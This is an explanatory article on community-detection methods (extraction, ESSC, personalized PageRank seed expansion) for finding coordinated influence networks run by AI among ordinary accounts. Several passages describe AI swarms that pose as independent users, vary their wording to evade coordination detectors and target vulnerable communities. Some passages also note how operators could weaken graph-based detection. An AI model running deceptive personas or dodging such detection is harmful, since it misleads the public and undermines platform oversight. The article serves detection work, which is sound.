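# Local community detection for finding AI-run influence networks among ordinary accounts

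## What is being looked for, and what does it mean to find a cluster in a social graph?

Influence operations on social media often use a coordinated network, which is a set of accounts that pose as independent users but are under common direction. The operator, perhaps a state agency, a political party or a firm that sells the service, gives each account its own name and picture and has them all push a message so that it seems widely supported. Investigators want to find the whole network, because an operator who loses one account can carry on with the rest.

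Community detection, a branch of network science, is one way to search for these networks. It starts from a social graph, whose nodes are accounts and whose ties are follows, friendships or interactions, and looks for sets of accounts with many ties among themselves and few to anyone else. Most methods assume that every account belongs to such a set, which suits this task badly because fifty fake accounts may sit among millions of ordinary ones, most of which belong to no tight group. Two local approaches don't make this assumption. Community extraction searches for one group at a time and judges it only by the ties inside it and the ties between it and the rest of the graph. Seed expansion grows a group outward from one or a few chosen accounts and uses only the nearby part of the graph. Both leave the other accounts unassigned. Accounts that belong to no tight group are called background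 accounts.

Statisticians developed extraction well before AI-run accounts became a concern. In these accounts, a language model mainly chooses the posts and actions, with little human input. Few studies have tried extraction on them, so most of the evidence comes from theory, simulations, related methods and older kinds of fake account.

### Ties, density and conductance

In a graph of six accounts, A, B and C are all friends with one another and form a triangle. D, E and F form a second triangle, and a single tie between C and D bridges the two. An account's degree is its number of ties, so C and D have degree 3 and the other four have degree 2. The density of a group is the share of possible ties among its members that exist. Each triangle has all three of its possible ties, so its density is 1, while the whole graph has 7 of 15 possible ties, a density of about 0.47. A boundary tie links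 a member of a group to an account outside it, as the tie between C and D does.

Conductance turns this into a single number for how well a group stands apart. Leskovec, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *Community Structure in Large Networks*, define it for a group that makes up no more than half of the graph as

φ = s / (s + 2e),

where s is the number of boundary ties and e the number of ties inside the group. Inside ties count twice because each adds to the degree of two members, so the denominator is just the sum of the members' degrees. For a triangle, s = 1 and e = 3, which gives 1/7. Every other way of cutting the six accounts in two does worse. A and B without C have one tie inside and two at the boundary, which gives 2/4, and an account on its own always scores 1. There is also a reading in terms of chance: start at a random end of a random tie in the triangle, follow the tie, and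 the probability of leaving the group is one in seven.

Groups with low conductance are common on real platforms and usually innocent. Leskovec and colleagues searched more than 100 real networks, the largest with nearly 14 million nodes, for the best-separated group at each size. The best groups had roughly 100 members, and in most cases a single tie connected them to the rest of the network. Beyond that size, conductance rose steadily as groups blended into a large common core. *Theoretical bounds on the network community profile from low-rank semi-definite programming* (2023) describes the same trend in LiveJournal, a blogging network of about 5 million accounts and 40 million ties.

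Sharply separate groups do exist at the size of a few dozen accounts, which helps in the search for fake networks, but many of these groups are innocent, such as sports clubs or families. Conductance measures separation, so a good score doesn't show that the accounts are under common control. It also doesn't guarantee that the members have anything to do with one another, since Leskovec and colleagues could often get a better score by combining unrelated pieces with no ties between them.

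### Dividing everyone, or pulling out one group

A partition divides the whole graph so that every account belongs to some group. *A testing based extraction algorithm for identifying significant communities in networks* (Wilson, Wang and colleagues, 2014) shows the problem this causes, using a simulated graph of 500 nodes with one hidden community of 50. Any two members of the community had a tie with probability 0.5, and every other pair with probability 0.05. Two popular partition methods each split the graph in two, and in both cases the half that best matched the hidden community also contained many background nodes. The paper's own extraction method separated the community from the background accurately.

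An earlier paper, *Community extraction for social networks* (Zhao, Levina and Zhu, 2010), explains why. Partition criteria are symmetric, so swapping the two sides leaves the score unchanged. Such a method has to make both sides reasonably tight, so it moves some of the loose accounts to the tight side. A criterion meant to tell a tight group from a sparse background should not treat the two alike. Zhao and colleagues therefore ignore ties among outsiders, reasoning that a friendship between two outsiders has no bearing on whether other people form a group. In their toy example, a group of 15 among 60 nodes, extraction recovered the group perfectly and partition did not.

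Detection methods can also miss small groups in graphs with no background. *Detectability of minority communities in networks* (Li and Peel, 2026) shows that a method may recover the large communities while merging the small ones into them.

In the 500-node example, a member of the hidden community can expect about 24 or 25 ties to fellow members and 22 or 23 to outsiders, so the group's conductance is about 0.48. That is far above 1/7, though 50 accounts drawn at random from the background would score about 0.9. Extraction can therefore find a group that isn't nearly cut off from the rest of the graph. It can find this one because ties among members are ten times as likely as ties to outsiders, and the extraction formula is based on that comparison.

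The share of accounts left unassigned varies with the network and the method. Wilson and colleagues ran their method on four real networks, and it left out 30% of the students in a Caltech Facebook network, 27% of a set of political blogs, 18% of the first author's Facebook friends and 83% of the addresses in the Enron email archive. None of these was a test on fake accounts. On the Caltech network, the method of Zhao and colleagues left out around 40%, and a third extraction method only 15%. The Enron figure is partly due to the data, which include only messages with an Enron employee on at least one end, so a close-knit group made up purely of outsiders could not have shown up.

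### The stochastic block model

Both toy graphs come from the stochastic block model, a random-graph model in which the chance of a tie depends only on the groups of the two accounts. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines the model for n nodes and k groups, where each node i has a group label c(i). A symmetric table P gives a probability for each pair of groups. Each pair of nodes i and j is tied with probability P(c(i), c(j)), independently of all other ties. If every entry of P is the same, the graph doesn't depend on the labels, so no method can recover them from it.

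The background can form one more group, whose members have the same low chance of a tie to everyone, including each other. In the 60-node example, the table gives the probability of a tie as 0.5 for two members of the community and 0.1 for every other pair.

The model is useful because whoever draws the graph knows the right answer. Researchers can count a method's mistakes, or prove that the mistakes vanish as the graph grows. The price is three assumptions:

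- Groups are fixed. Each account belongs to exactly one and stays there.
- Ties are independent. Whether A knows B has no influence on whether B knows C, once the groups are given.
- Within a group, all accounts have the same chances, so they all have the same expected degree.

Real platforms violate all of these assumptions to some extent. People change their circles. They also follow back those who follow them and meet friends of friends, which produces many reciprocated ties and triangles. *The Multivariate Community Hawkes Model for Dependent Relational Events in Continuous-time Networks* (2022) notes that the block model does not reproduce these patterns. A celebrity's degree is also far higher than a private person's. Wilson and colleagues avoid this last problem by comparing the observed graph with one that keeps every account's degree and rewires the ties at random. A coordinated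 network, if anything, fits the model worse than ordinary users do, because one instruction from the operator can create hundreds of ties at once.

This could matter a lot even for a method with a proof behind it. Hopkins, Hua and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimal Robust Community Detection* that algorithms designed for such models can rely on features of the random input that have little to do with the groups, and then fail when the input deviates even slightly. Their own algorithm still labels accounts with close to the best possible accuracy after an adversary has altered a small constant fraction of the ties. But it does so for two communities of about equal size, which is a different problem from finding fifty accounts in a million. On a graph that large, all the ties of a small fake network could fit within the fraction of altered ties that the algorithm is built to tolerate.

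### Scoring a detector

Suppose a method flags some accounts and an investigator later learns which ones truly belonged to the network. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are in the network. Recall is the share of the network that the method flagged. With TP for network accounts flagged, FP for ordinary accounts flagged and FN for network accounts missed,

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

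Many detectors give each account a score instead of a yes or no, and leave the user to choose the cut-off. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of ordinary accounts flagged by mistake, for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve, or AUC, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that scores accounts at random. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen network account scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

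AUC is popular but easy to misread when targets are rare. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) apply a classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 to two samples, one with 10 positives and 10 negatives and the other with 5 positives and 15 negatives. The ROC plot would be the same for both samples because neither rate changes, but precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33.

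On a social platform the imbalance is far more extreme. Imagine a million accounts, 100 of them in a coordinated network, and a detector that catches 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A ROC curve drawn with straight lines through that point has an area of about 0.95, which sounds excellent, but the detector flags 9,999 accounts outside the network, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts belongs to it. Random guessing would find one in ten thousand, so the detector might be worth having as a first filter for human investigators, but it would be useless as grounds for suspending accounts.

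Extraction alone usually returns a set of accounts without a score for each, so its results are a single pair of precision and recall values. This pair can't be compared directly with an AUC from another kind of detector.

### What changes when language models run the accounts

Older fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting the same text at the same moment, on a schedule. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026) that this weakness may disappear. They describe a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, and that coordinate toward shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

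Detectors of coordinated behaviour generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. The policy article argues that AI-run networks can reduce this similarity enough for such detectors to miss them. A language model can give every account its own voice, with slang that suits the setting, and the operator can add realistic portraits and irregular posting times. This is plausible, but the argument is about what such systems could do, and the article does not measure how much accuracy any detector loses.

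If the argument holds, ties become more attractive as evidence, since varied wording doesn't hide who follows whom. But in the same article, Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to map the social graph, pick out vulnerable communities and win followers in them. This is a reason for caution, because every ordinary follower adds a boundary tie. If A, B and C in the earlier triangle each win two followers from outside the six accounts, the boundary ties go from 1 to 7 and conductance rises from 1/7 to 7/13, although the ties among the three have not changed. Schroeder and colleagues still recommend that platforms monitor continuously for statistically unusual coordination. They expect attackers to respond by training swarms to imitate genuine grassroots campaigns, and they call the contest an arms race.

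Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that, as of October 2026, there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect hybrid operations to come earlier, in which people supply strategy and local knowledge while models supply volume, translation and believable personas. In a hybrid operation, a person may still decide which accounts befriend each other and which posts they all promote, and those choices can leave a pattern in the graph however well the model writes.

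## How does community extraction separate one group and leave everyone else unassigned?

Zhao and colleagues give every candidate set of accounts S a score and extract the set with the highest one. With Sᶜ for all the accounts outside S, and |S| and |Sᶜ| for the sizes of the two sets, the score is

W(S) = O(S)/|S|² − B(S)/(|S||Sᶜ|),

where O(S) is twice the number of ties inside S and B(S) is the number of boundary ties. A set of this size has room for roughly |S|²/2 ties inside it, so the first fraction is close to its density. It has room for |S||Sᶜ| boundary ties, so the second fraction is the share of those that exist. W is therefore the rate of ties inside the group minus the rate of ties across its boundary.

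Because W compares rates, the hidden community of 50 accounts in the 500-node example scores about 0.44 even though it has many boundary ties. A random set of 50 background accounts scores about zero.

The formula doesn't count ties between two accounts outside S, so the rest of the graph can contain families, fan clubs or a second coordinated network without changing S's score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may also make extraction steadier as a network changes over time.

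### The toy example in numbers

In the 60-node toy example, with tie chances of 0.5 between members and 0.1 for every other pair, the expected numbers of ties give these scores (the last column is for the adjusted score explained below):

| Candidate set | Rate inside | Rate across boundary | W | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 members | 105/225 = 0.467 | 67.5/675 = 0.100 | 0.367 | 247.5 |
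| Members plus 5 outsiders | 122/400 = 0.305 | 80/800 = 0.100 | 0.205 | 164 |
| Only 10 of the members | 45/100 = 0.450 | 70/500 = 0.140 | 0.310 | 155 |

Adding five outsiders to the group lowers the rate of ties inside it. Leaving out five members lowers the score less. Most of that drop comes from the boundary fraction, because ties to the missing five now count as boundary ties.

Modularity, the most popular partition score, is the share of all ties that fall within either side of a split, minus the share expected if ties were random but every account kept its degree. On expected counts, modularity is also higher for the true group in this example, at 0.169 for the correct split and 0.132 after five average outsiders join. But if an outsider has six ties, three of them to members, and everyone else has the expected number of ties, moving that outsider into the group raises modularity.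 About one in six outsiders with six ties will have that many to members by chance.

An outsider needs at least six or seven ties to members before adding it raises W, and only about two outsiders in a thousand have even six. W differs from modularity here because modularity depends on where an account's own ties go, while W depends on how much of the group the account is tied to. For the outsider with three ties to members, half of its ties go into the group, which is a lot for an outsider. But those ties reach only 3 of the 15 members, and a real member is tied to about half of the others.

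### Why the score needs an adjustment

W has a weakness for tiny groups. In a graph of 1,000 accounts, three mutual friends with 20 outside ties each score about 0.65. A ring of 50 accounts with half of all possible ties among them, and also 20 outside ties each, scores about 0.47. The friends win because the graph is so large that their boundary ties hardly register. Zhao and colleagues therefore multiply the score by the sizes of the two sets:

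Wₐ(S) = |S||Sᶜ| × W(S).

The multiplier is largest when S is half the graph, so it penalizes very small and very large sets. With it, the ring of 50 scores more than eleven times as high as the three friends.

The adjustment also changes who counts as a member. W is built from averages, so dropping a below-average member can raise it. In the toy graph, a typical member has seven ties to the others, and removing a member with five or fewer raises W. About one member in five has that few by chance. The adjusted score would remove only members with four or fewer, or about one in eleven. The drawback is that an outsider can now get in with five ties to the group.

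Simulations in the same paper show both sides of this trade-off. The first had 1,000 accounts in two dense communities, of 100 and 900, with no background accounts. All the methods extracted pure groups but differed in how many accounts they wrongly left out. Of the accounts outside the extracted group, the share that belonged outside was 1.00 for plain W, 0.84 for modularity and 0.71 for the adjusted score. When the smaller community had 200 or more members, all three methods gave the correct result.

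The ranking of the methods changed in sparser graphs with one community and a background, which look more like a social platform. The chance of a tie was 0.05 for background accounts and between 0.1 and 0.2 for two members. At 0.1, plain W tended to pick out small clusters and miss most of the real community. The adjusted score did best overall. Modularity missed slightly fewer members, but its groups were much less pure because it put about half the background in each of its two groups. Zhao and colleagues use the adjusted score on all their real networks. An investigator looking for a loosely tied fake network would have good reason to do the same, though these graphs contained no accounts that were trying to hide.

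### Searching, repeating and stopping

Even 60 accounts have more than a billion billion subsets, and no known fast method is sure to find the best one. Zhao and colleagues use tabu search, which improves a guess one account at a time:

1. Start from a random assignment of accounts to "in" or "out".
2. Go through the accounts in order. If switching one of them beats the best score so far, make the switch and start again from the first account.
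3. If no switch does that, make the one that raises the current score most, or lowers it least.
4. Bar each switched account from switching back for a set number of rounds. This is the "tabu", and it lets the search climb down from a mediocre peak without returning to it at once.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the best set seen at any point.

The result depends on the starting guess, so the search runs from ten different starts on each real network. After finding a group, the procedure removes it and searches again among the remaining accounts. It stops when the best candidate group has fewer than five members, and the accounts left over are background. The groups come out in order of strength, and the procedure never splits a group after extracting it.

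Community extraction has been applied to a friendship network of 71 American school students in six grades, who named their close friends and answered questions about how strong each friendship was. The stopping rule gave seven groups that followed the grades fairly well, and one of them picked out the smallest grade, which had four students. Modularity with six groups merged much of one grade with another and split those four students among three groups. It also had to put two students with no ties to anyone into groups. Grades are easy to detect, however, because students in the same grade meet every day.

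The search can be very slow. Komolafe, Fong and Sengupta (2021), in *Scalable Community Extraction of Text Networks for Automated Grouping in Medical Databases*, applied the adjusted score to 2,072 hospital safety reports, weighting ties by text similarity. One iteration of the tabu search took more than 120 hours. They cut this to about 22 hours by splitting the collection into batches of 200, then merging groups from different batches that were nearly as similar to each other as they were internally. This shortcut would be risky in a search for fake accounts. If 50 of 2,072 accounts belonged to a ring, a random batch of 200 would hold about five of them, barely enough to meet the five-account minimum.

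The stopping rule is also rather arbitrary. Komolafe and colleagues kept extracting groups until 30 or fewer reports remained, which put almost every report in a group even though they had chosen extraction because some reports might not belong to any. More principled rules exist for partitions. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing To Estimate The Number Of Communities* (2025) uses a sequence of statistical tests to decide how many groups a block model has, and proves that the answer becomes correct as the graph grows. But an investigator who knows the number of groups still doesn't know whether a particular set of accounts is a real group.

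### What the consistency theorem promises

Zhao and colleagues prove that extraction works on large graphs drawn from the stochastic block model. Their theorem is for one group and the rest of the graph. Let p11 be the chance of a tie between two members, p22 the chance for two outsiders and p12 the chance for one of each. The probability that the highest-scoring set is exactly the true group approaches 1 as the number of accounts n grows, provided that

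- p11 > p12, so members have more ties to each other than to outsiders, pair for pair;
- p11 > p22, so the group is denser than the rest;
- p11 + p22 > 2p12, so ties within the two sides are on average more likely than ties between them;
- the average degree grows faster than log n;
- the group stays a fixed share of the graph.

The same conditions are enough for the adjusted score.

The proof replaces the observed ties with their expected rates, which is safe in the limit because there are enough ties to average out the noise. It then finds the set with the highest expected score, W. Extracting exactly the group gives an expected W of p11 − p12, and extracting the rest of the graph gives p22 − p12. When p11 + p22 > 2p12, every set that mixes members and outsiders scores less than the better of these two, and when p11 > p22, the group scores higher than the rest of the graph. Together, these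 two conditions imply the third, p11 > p12.

If the outsiders are all background, p12 and p22 are equal, and the three inequalities only require p11 to be larger than both. The toy example meets this condition, since 0.5 is well above 0.1. On a platform where two random users almost never know each other, p22 is close to zero, so members must be more than twice as likely to have a tie to each other as to an outsider. An operator could try to erase that margin.

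The requirement that the group be a fixed share of the graph is a bigger obstacle. A ring that stays at fifty accounts while its platform grows from a million users to a billion is a shrinking share, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also covers only the highest-scoring set, which tabu search may not find, and it gives no guarantee when the graph contains no group.

### Testing whether the group is real

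Some set always has the highest W, even in a graph whose ties are completely random, so the top-scoring set may not be a real community. Partition scores have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Core-Periphery and Community Detection Paradigms* (2025) notes that random networks can have splits with deceptively high modularity. Zhao and colleagues list a significance test as future work.

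Wilson and colleagues' method, ESSC (Extraction of Statistically Significant Communities), separated the 500-node graph accurately. It tests each account separately to see whether it has more ties to the group than chance would explain, and does not compute an overall score for the group.

Chance here means the configuration model, a random graph that keeps every account's degree. Imagine cutting each tie in the middle and joining the loose ends at random. The probability that a given loose end joins a member of the group B is then about

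p(B) = (sum of the members' degrees) / (sum of all degrees).

An account with d ties should have about d × p(B) of them in the group, and the number of ties to the group is approximately binomial. The account's p-value is the probability of getting at least as many ties to the group as it really has.

In the 500-node graph, members have about 47 ties each and background accounts about 25, so p(B) is roughly 0.17. If ties formed at random, a member would have about 8 ties to the group. A typical member has 24 or 25, which would happen by chance less than one time in a million. A typical background account has two or three, fewer than the four expected by chance. Popular accounts get no advantage, because an account with many ties also needs more of them in the group to stand out.

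Testing every account in a large graph at the usual 5% threshold would produce many false alarms. ESSC therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of the n accounts tested from smallest to largest and accepts the first k accounts, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/n. If it accepts 50 accounts out of 500, for example, the cut-off is 0.005. The procedure aims to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the accepted accounts are there by chance.

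ESSC starts its search with the highest-degree account and all its neighbours. It tests every account in the graph against this set, replaces the set with the accounts that pass, and repeats until the set stops changing. In the final group, every member has significantly many ties to the group and no outsider does. The next search starts from the highest-degree account that isn't yet in a group, and the procedure ends when a search returns an empty set. Groups can overlap, and accounts that belong to no group are background.

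A referee of the paper pointed out that this order of searching can miss groups. If the best-connected accounts sit in a part of the graph with no groups, the first search can find nothing, and ESSC then stops before reaching a real group elsewhere. On a platform, a celebrity whose followers don't know each other could cause this, and new fake accounts with few ties would be among the last starting points. Wilson and colleagues suggest starting a search from every account's neighbourhood instead, though they never needed to in their own tests.

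The p-values are also only approximate. The random model takes its degrees from the graph being tested, which is why Wilson and colleagues call the testing view informal. The search also picks the group because its members are tightly tied, which makes their ties look more surprising than they would for a group named in advance. ESSC still seems to avoid false groups well. Wilson and colleagues ran it on 600 random graphs with no communities, each with 1,000 accounts, and it assigned every account to the background each time.

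ESSC also did well on graphs that contained communities. With one community hidden among 2,000 accounts and ties ten times as likely between members, ESSC recovered it almost perfectly at sizes down to 80 accounts, or 4% of the graph. The score of Zhao and colleagues did nearly as well on the smallest groups, but that test gave it the advantage of a known number of communities, exactly one. In another test, half of the accounts were background and the rest belonged to many communities. ESSC was close to perfect until members had about half of their ties outside their own community, and it found nothing once they had more than about 60% outside. This kind of failure is fairly safe for an investigator because nobody gets accused, but an empty result doesn't mean that a platform is free of influence networks.

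On the Caltech Facebook network, Wilson and colleagues used the extracted groups to predict which dormitory each student lived in. ESSC's groups gave wrong predictions for 9% of students, compared with 26% for modularity and 53% for the method of Zhao and colleagues. ESSC took less than two seconds on this network and about ten minutes on the Enron archive, which has nearly 37,000 addresses.

The results depend somewhat on the error rate the user allows. On Caltech, raising it from 1% to 10% cut the background from 30% of students to 19%. The background was less stable for the political blogs, at 29% of blogs with an error rate of 7%, about 1% at 8%, and 26% at 9%. The paper describes ESSC as insensitive to this choice, which is mostly true in its tables, but anyone who wants to treat background accounts as cleared of suspicion should run it at several error rates.

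### Later methods

Simple ties leave out much of the data platforms hold, such as whether two accounts exchanged one message or a thousand. Palowitch, Bhamidi and Nobel (2016), in *Significance-based community detection in weighted networks*, extend ESSC to weighted ties with a method called CCME. CCME adds up the weights of an account's ties to the group and compares the total with a random model that preserves, on average, each account's number of ties and total weight. They also prove that the core search is consistent under a weighted block model, a result that Wilson and colleagues had left open for ESSC. An older method, OSLOM, also accepts weights, but Palowitch and colleagues warn that it has no explicit random model for them and may report spurious groups.

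*Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble* (Arthur, 2026) describes a test that accounts for how searching for the best groups can make them look surprising even when they arise by chance. The user first chooses a pattern, such as two dense groups with few ties between them, plus an unassigned set that adds nothing to the score. The method finds the best fit to this pattern in the real graph, then generates many random graphs and searches each of them just as hard. The p-value is the share of random graphs whose best fit is at least as good as the real graph's.

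Arthur also points out that the configuration model is a rather weak standard, because most real networks have more structure than their degrees alone imply. ESSC has the same weakness, so a family or a sports club would easily pass its test. Arthur's method can use stricter random models, such as one that accounts for the distance between people. But its running time grows with the square of the number of accounts, which limits it for now to graphs of about 100 to 1,000 nodes, so it could check a suspicious part of a platform but not search the whole platform.

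Some recent methods repeat an extraction step but drop the comparison with the boundary. Vu-Le, Lamy and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Subgraph Clustering and a New Cluster Ensemble Method*, repeatedly remove the set of nodes with the most ties per node. On 74 synthetic networks, their method placed an average of 63.5% of nodes in groups. Pairs that it put together usually belonged together, but it missed many other pairs that did. The score also favors large groups over small ones. Fifty accounts that are all tied to each other have 24.5 ties per account, so any larger group whose members average more than 49 ties to each other has a higher score. The method ran out of memory on five real networks of about 850,000 to 14 million nodes.

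Another approach keeps the partition and repairs it afterwards. *Improving community detection via community association strength scores* (2025) divides all accounts into groups with Leiden, a fast partition method, then ranks them by how weakly they are attached to their assigned group, so the weakest can be treated as outliers. This can clean up a group that contains too many outsiders. It helps less if the partition has already merged a small ring into a large community, because the ring's members may look well attached there.

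*Finding Many Overlapping Dense Subgraphs Using Triadic Cohorts* (Basu and Seshadhri, 2026) presents CohortRecovery, the most promising method for large networks. It first looks at triangles, which are sets of three accounts that all have ties to each other, and deletes every tie that belongs to too few of them given how many ties its two accounts have. This removes most ties between chance acquaintances. Then it picks starting accounts with no remaining ties between them and grows a dense set around each. On a network from the social site Orkut with 117 million ties, the method took less than eight minutes on ordinary hardware.

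Basu and Seshadhri's guarantee doesn't need a block model. They define a cohort as a set in which any two members are at most two steps apart, every tie is part of many triangles, and no part is nearly cut off from the rest. If the cohort has at least one member whose ties are each in few triangles that reach outside it, then some output set contains almost the whole cohort and is at most a constant factor larger. A cohort can be a tiny share of the graph, unlike the group in the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, but each member must have at least a fixed fraction of its ties inside the cohort. If that fraction is a tenth, an account with 1,000 ties needs 100 of them to fellow members, so a fake account that has gained many ordinary followers would no longer fit the definition.

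Basu and Seshadhri also designed CohortRecovery to cover as much of a graph as possible, rather than to find one suspicious group. On many of their datasets, it placed more than a quarter of all nodes in sets with over 80% of the possible ties. On a large platform, it would produce a very long list of groups, nearly all of them presumably innocent. They tested it on standard network datasets and simulated graphs, but did not measure how well it finds coordinated accounts.

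## How can a cluster be grown outward from one suspected account?

An investigator often starts with one account, perhaps because a user reported it, and wants to find the others that belong with it. This doesn't require searching the whole platform for its tightest group. *Using PageRank to Locally Partition a Graph* (Andersen, Chung and Lang, 2006) describes the best-known method of expanding from such a seed account. The method ranks accounts by how often a random walk from the seed visits them, then cuts the ranking where the group above the cut has the lowest conductance.

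### A walk that keeps returning to the seed

Imagine a walker who starts at the seed. At each step, the walker jumps back to the seed with probability α. Otherwise the walker tosses a coin and either stays put or follows a random tie of the current account. (The pauses only make the mathematics easier.) In the long run, the share of time spent at each account settles at a fixed value, called the account's personalized PageRank. Ordinary PageRank, which Google's founders proposed for ranking web pages, restarts from a random page instead of a chosen one. If p(u) is the value for account u and d(u) is its degree, then

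p(u) = α s(u) + (1 − α) [p(u)/2 + Σ p(v)/(2d(v))],

where s(u) is 1 for the seed and 0 for everyone else, and the sum runs over all accounts v that have a tie to u.

In the earlier example, a single tie between C and D joins two triangles, A-B-C and D-E-F. With A as the seed and α = 0.2, the walker spends 45.3% of the time at A, 20.3% at B, 23.3% at C, 6.7% at D, and 2.2% each at E and F. A's own triangle therefore accounts for 89% of the time. With a smaller α, the walker jumps back to A less often and wanders farther, so the method can find larger groups.

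Snowball sampling, a simpler alternative, collects every account within a fixed number of steps of the seed. Chen, Zhang and Rohe (2019), in *Targeted sampling from massive block model graphs with personalized PageRank*, point out that it treats an account that shares ten friends with the seed the same as one that shares a single friend, and that it can take in the entire network within about six steps. The random walk instead favors accounts connected to the seed by many short paths.

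### Pushing probability through the graph

Solving the equation exactly would involve every account on the platform. Andersen and colleagues approximate it with a procedure that keeps two numbers for each account: p, its score so far, and r, the probability waiting there to be handed out. At the start, the seed has r = 1 and everything else is zero. A push on account u does three things:

1. It adds a share α of r(u) to the score p(u), where it stays.
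2. It leaves half of the remainder at u as the new r(u).
3. It divides the other half equally among u's neighbours, adding to their r.

The procedure pushes any account whose r is at least ε times its degree, and stops when there are none left. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 for A and B and 0.3 for C and D. Six pushes are enough:

| Push on | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) | r(D) |
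|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| A | 0.280 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0 |
| B | 0.280 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.112 | 0.336 | 0 |
| C | 0.280 | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.261 | 0.157 | 0.134 | 0.045 |
| A | 0.332 | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.104 | 0.209 | 0.187 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.332 | 0.098 | 0.067 | 0.146 | 0.084 | 0.228 | 0.045 |

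D receives a little probability but never enough for a push, so the procedure doesn't look at D's other ties and never reaches E or F. The scores are still well below their exact values because about half of the probability is still in r. A smaller ε would bring them closer but would require more pushes over a wider area. The error in any account's score is at most ε times that account's degree.

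The running time is at most of order 1/(αε), however large the graph is. A push on u takes time proportional to d(u) and permanently moves at least αε × d(u) from r to p. Since r adds up to 1 at the start, the degrees of the pushed accounts, counted once per push, add up to at most 1/(αε). In the example this limit is 50, and the degrees for the six pushes add up to 13. With α = 0.1 and ε = 1/50,000, the limit is 500,000. At that ε, the procedure also never pushes an account with more than 50,000 ties, because r can't exceed 1. So if a fake account follows a celebrity with more ties than that, the search doesn't go through all of the celebrity's followers.

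Each push needs only one account's list of ties, so outsiders can use the method without a copy of the whole graph. Chen and colleagues did this on Twitter, requesting each account's ties through its API when the search reached that account.

### Dividing by degree and sweeping

The next step divides each score by the account's degree and sorts the accounts by the result, from highest to lowest. A walker who never jumped back would visit accounts in proportion to their degree, so accounts with many ties get high scores wherever the walk begins. In the exact values above, C scores higher than B only because it has an extra tie, to the other triangle, and after the division B comes before C.

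The sweep then computes the conductance of the first account alone, the first two, the first three and so on, and returns the set with the lowest value. In the example, the conductance falls from 1 for A alone to 1/7 for the whole triangle. The sweep stops there because no other account has a score. With the exact values, it would go on to add D, and the conductance would rise to 1/2.

Chen and colleagues show how much dividing by degree can change the results. When they started from CNN's Twitter account, the 15 accounts with the highest undivided scores were CNN's other accounts, its well-known presenters and reporters, BBC Breaking News and Pope Francis. After they adjusted the scores for degree, with some smoothing, the top accounts belonged mainly to CNN's producers, journalists and other staff. They regard the two lists as complementary. For a search that starts from a fake account,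 the adjusted list seems more useful, because other fakes are more likely to resemble the little-known staff than the well-known accounts.

### What the guarantees cover

Andersen and colleagues prove that the method finds a fairly well-separated set if a very well-separated one surrounds the seed. Let C be a group with conductance Φ whose members' degrees add up to k. If α is 10Φ and ε is at most 1/(10k), then for many seeds in C the sweep finds a set with conductance of order √(Φ log k). The degrees of these seeds add up to at least half of k.

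From a good seed, the walker spends at least 1 − Φ/α of the time inside C. For the triangle, this lower bound is only 29%, while the actual figure is 89%. The rest of the proof shows that if the walker's share of time in one region is much larger than that region's share of all ties, some set in the sweep must have low conductance, because without such a bottleneck the walker would have spread out.

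The guarantee is too weak to cover a small fake network. For a ring of 50 accounts with 100 ties each, k = 5,000. With the constants in the proof, the bound on the conductance is √(90α ln(30√k)), which drops below 1 only if α is less than about 0.0015. Since Φ can be at most a tenth of α, the ring could not have even one boundary tie. The theorem also doesn't cover the 50-account community in the earlier 500-node graph, whose conductance is 0.48, although extraction finds that community accurately. Seed expansion may well work in such cases, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

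A low conductance also doesn't mean that the sweep has found C. Zhu, Lattanzi and Mirrokni (2013), in *Local Graph Clustering Beyond Cheeger's Inequality*, address this by considering how well connected the group is internally. Their measure, Conn, is 1 divided by the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which a walker confined to the group could be anywhere in it. Conn is high for fifty accounts that are all tied to each other, but low for two sets of 25 with a single tie between them, because a walker takes a long time to cross from one set to the other.

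When Conn is sufficiently large compared with Φ, the conductance guarantee improves to order Φ/√Conn. The analysis also bounds the errors, which is more useful to an investigator. The total degree of the outsiders wrongly included, as a fraction of the group's total degree, is at most a constant times Φ/Conn, and the same bound holds for the members missed. This is close to a guarantee of precision and recall, with accounts weighted by their number of ties. The walker leaves the group between jumps if α is far below Φ, and returns to the seed before reaching the more distant members if α is far above Conn. Zhu and colleagues therefore set α near Conn, while earlier work set it near Φ.

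Zhu and colleagues also construct graphs on which no sweep over personalized PageRank can beat their conductance bound, whichever group member it starts from. They report that a later method based on network flows gets within a constant factor of the group's own conductance but has no guarantee about which accounts are in the set. An investigator would probably want that guarantee.

Groups with a low Conn are a weakness of the method. Green, Balakrishnan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Local Spectral Clustering of Density Upper Level Sets*, study graphs that link nearby data points. They prove that the method recovers compact clusters but can fail on badly shaped ones, even with unlimited data. An operator who arranged accounts in a long chain would create a similar difficulty.

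### When the lowest conductance is the wrong target

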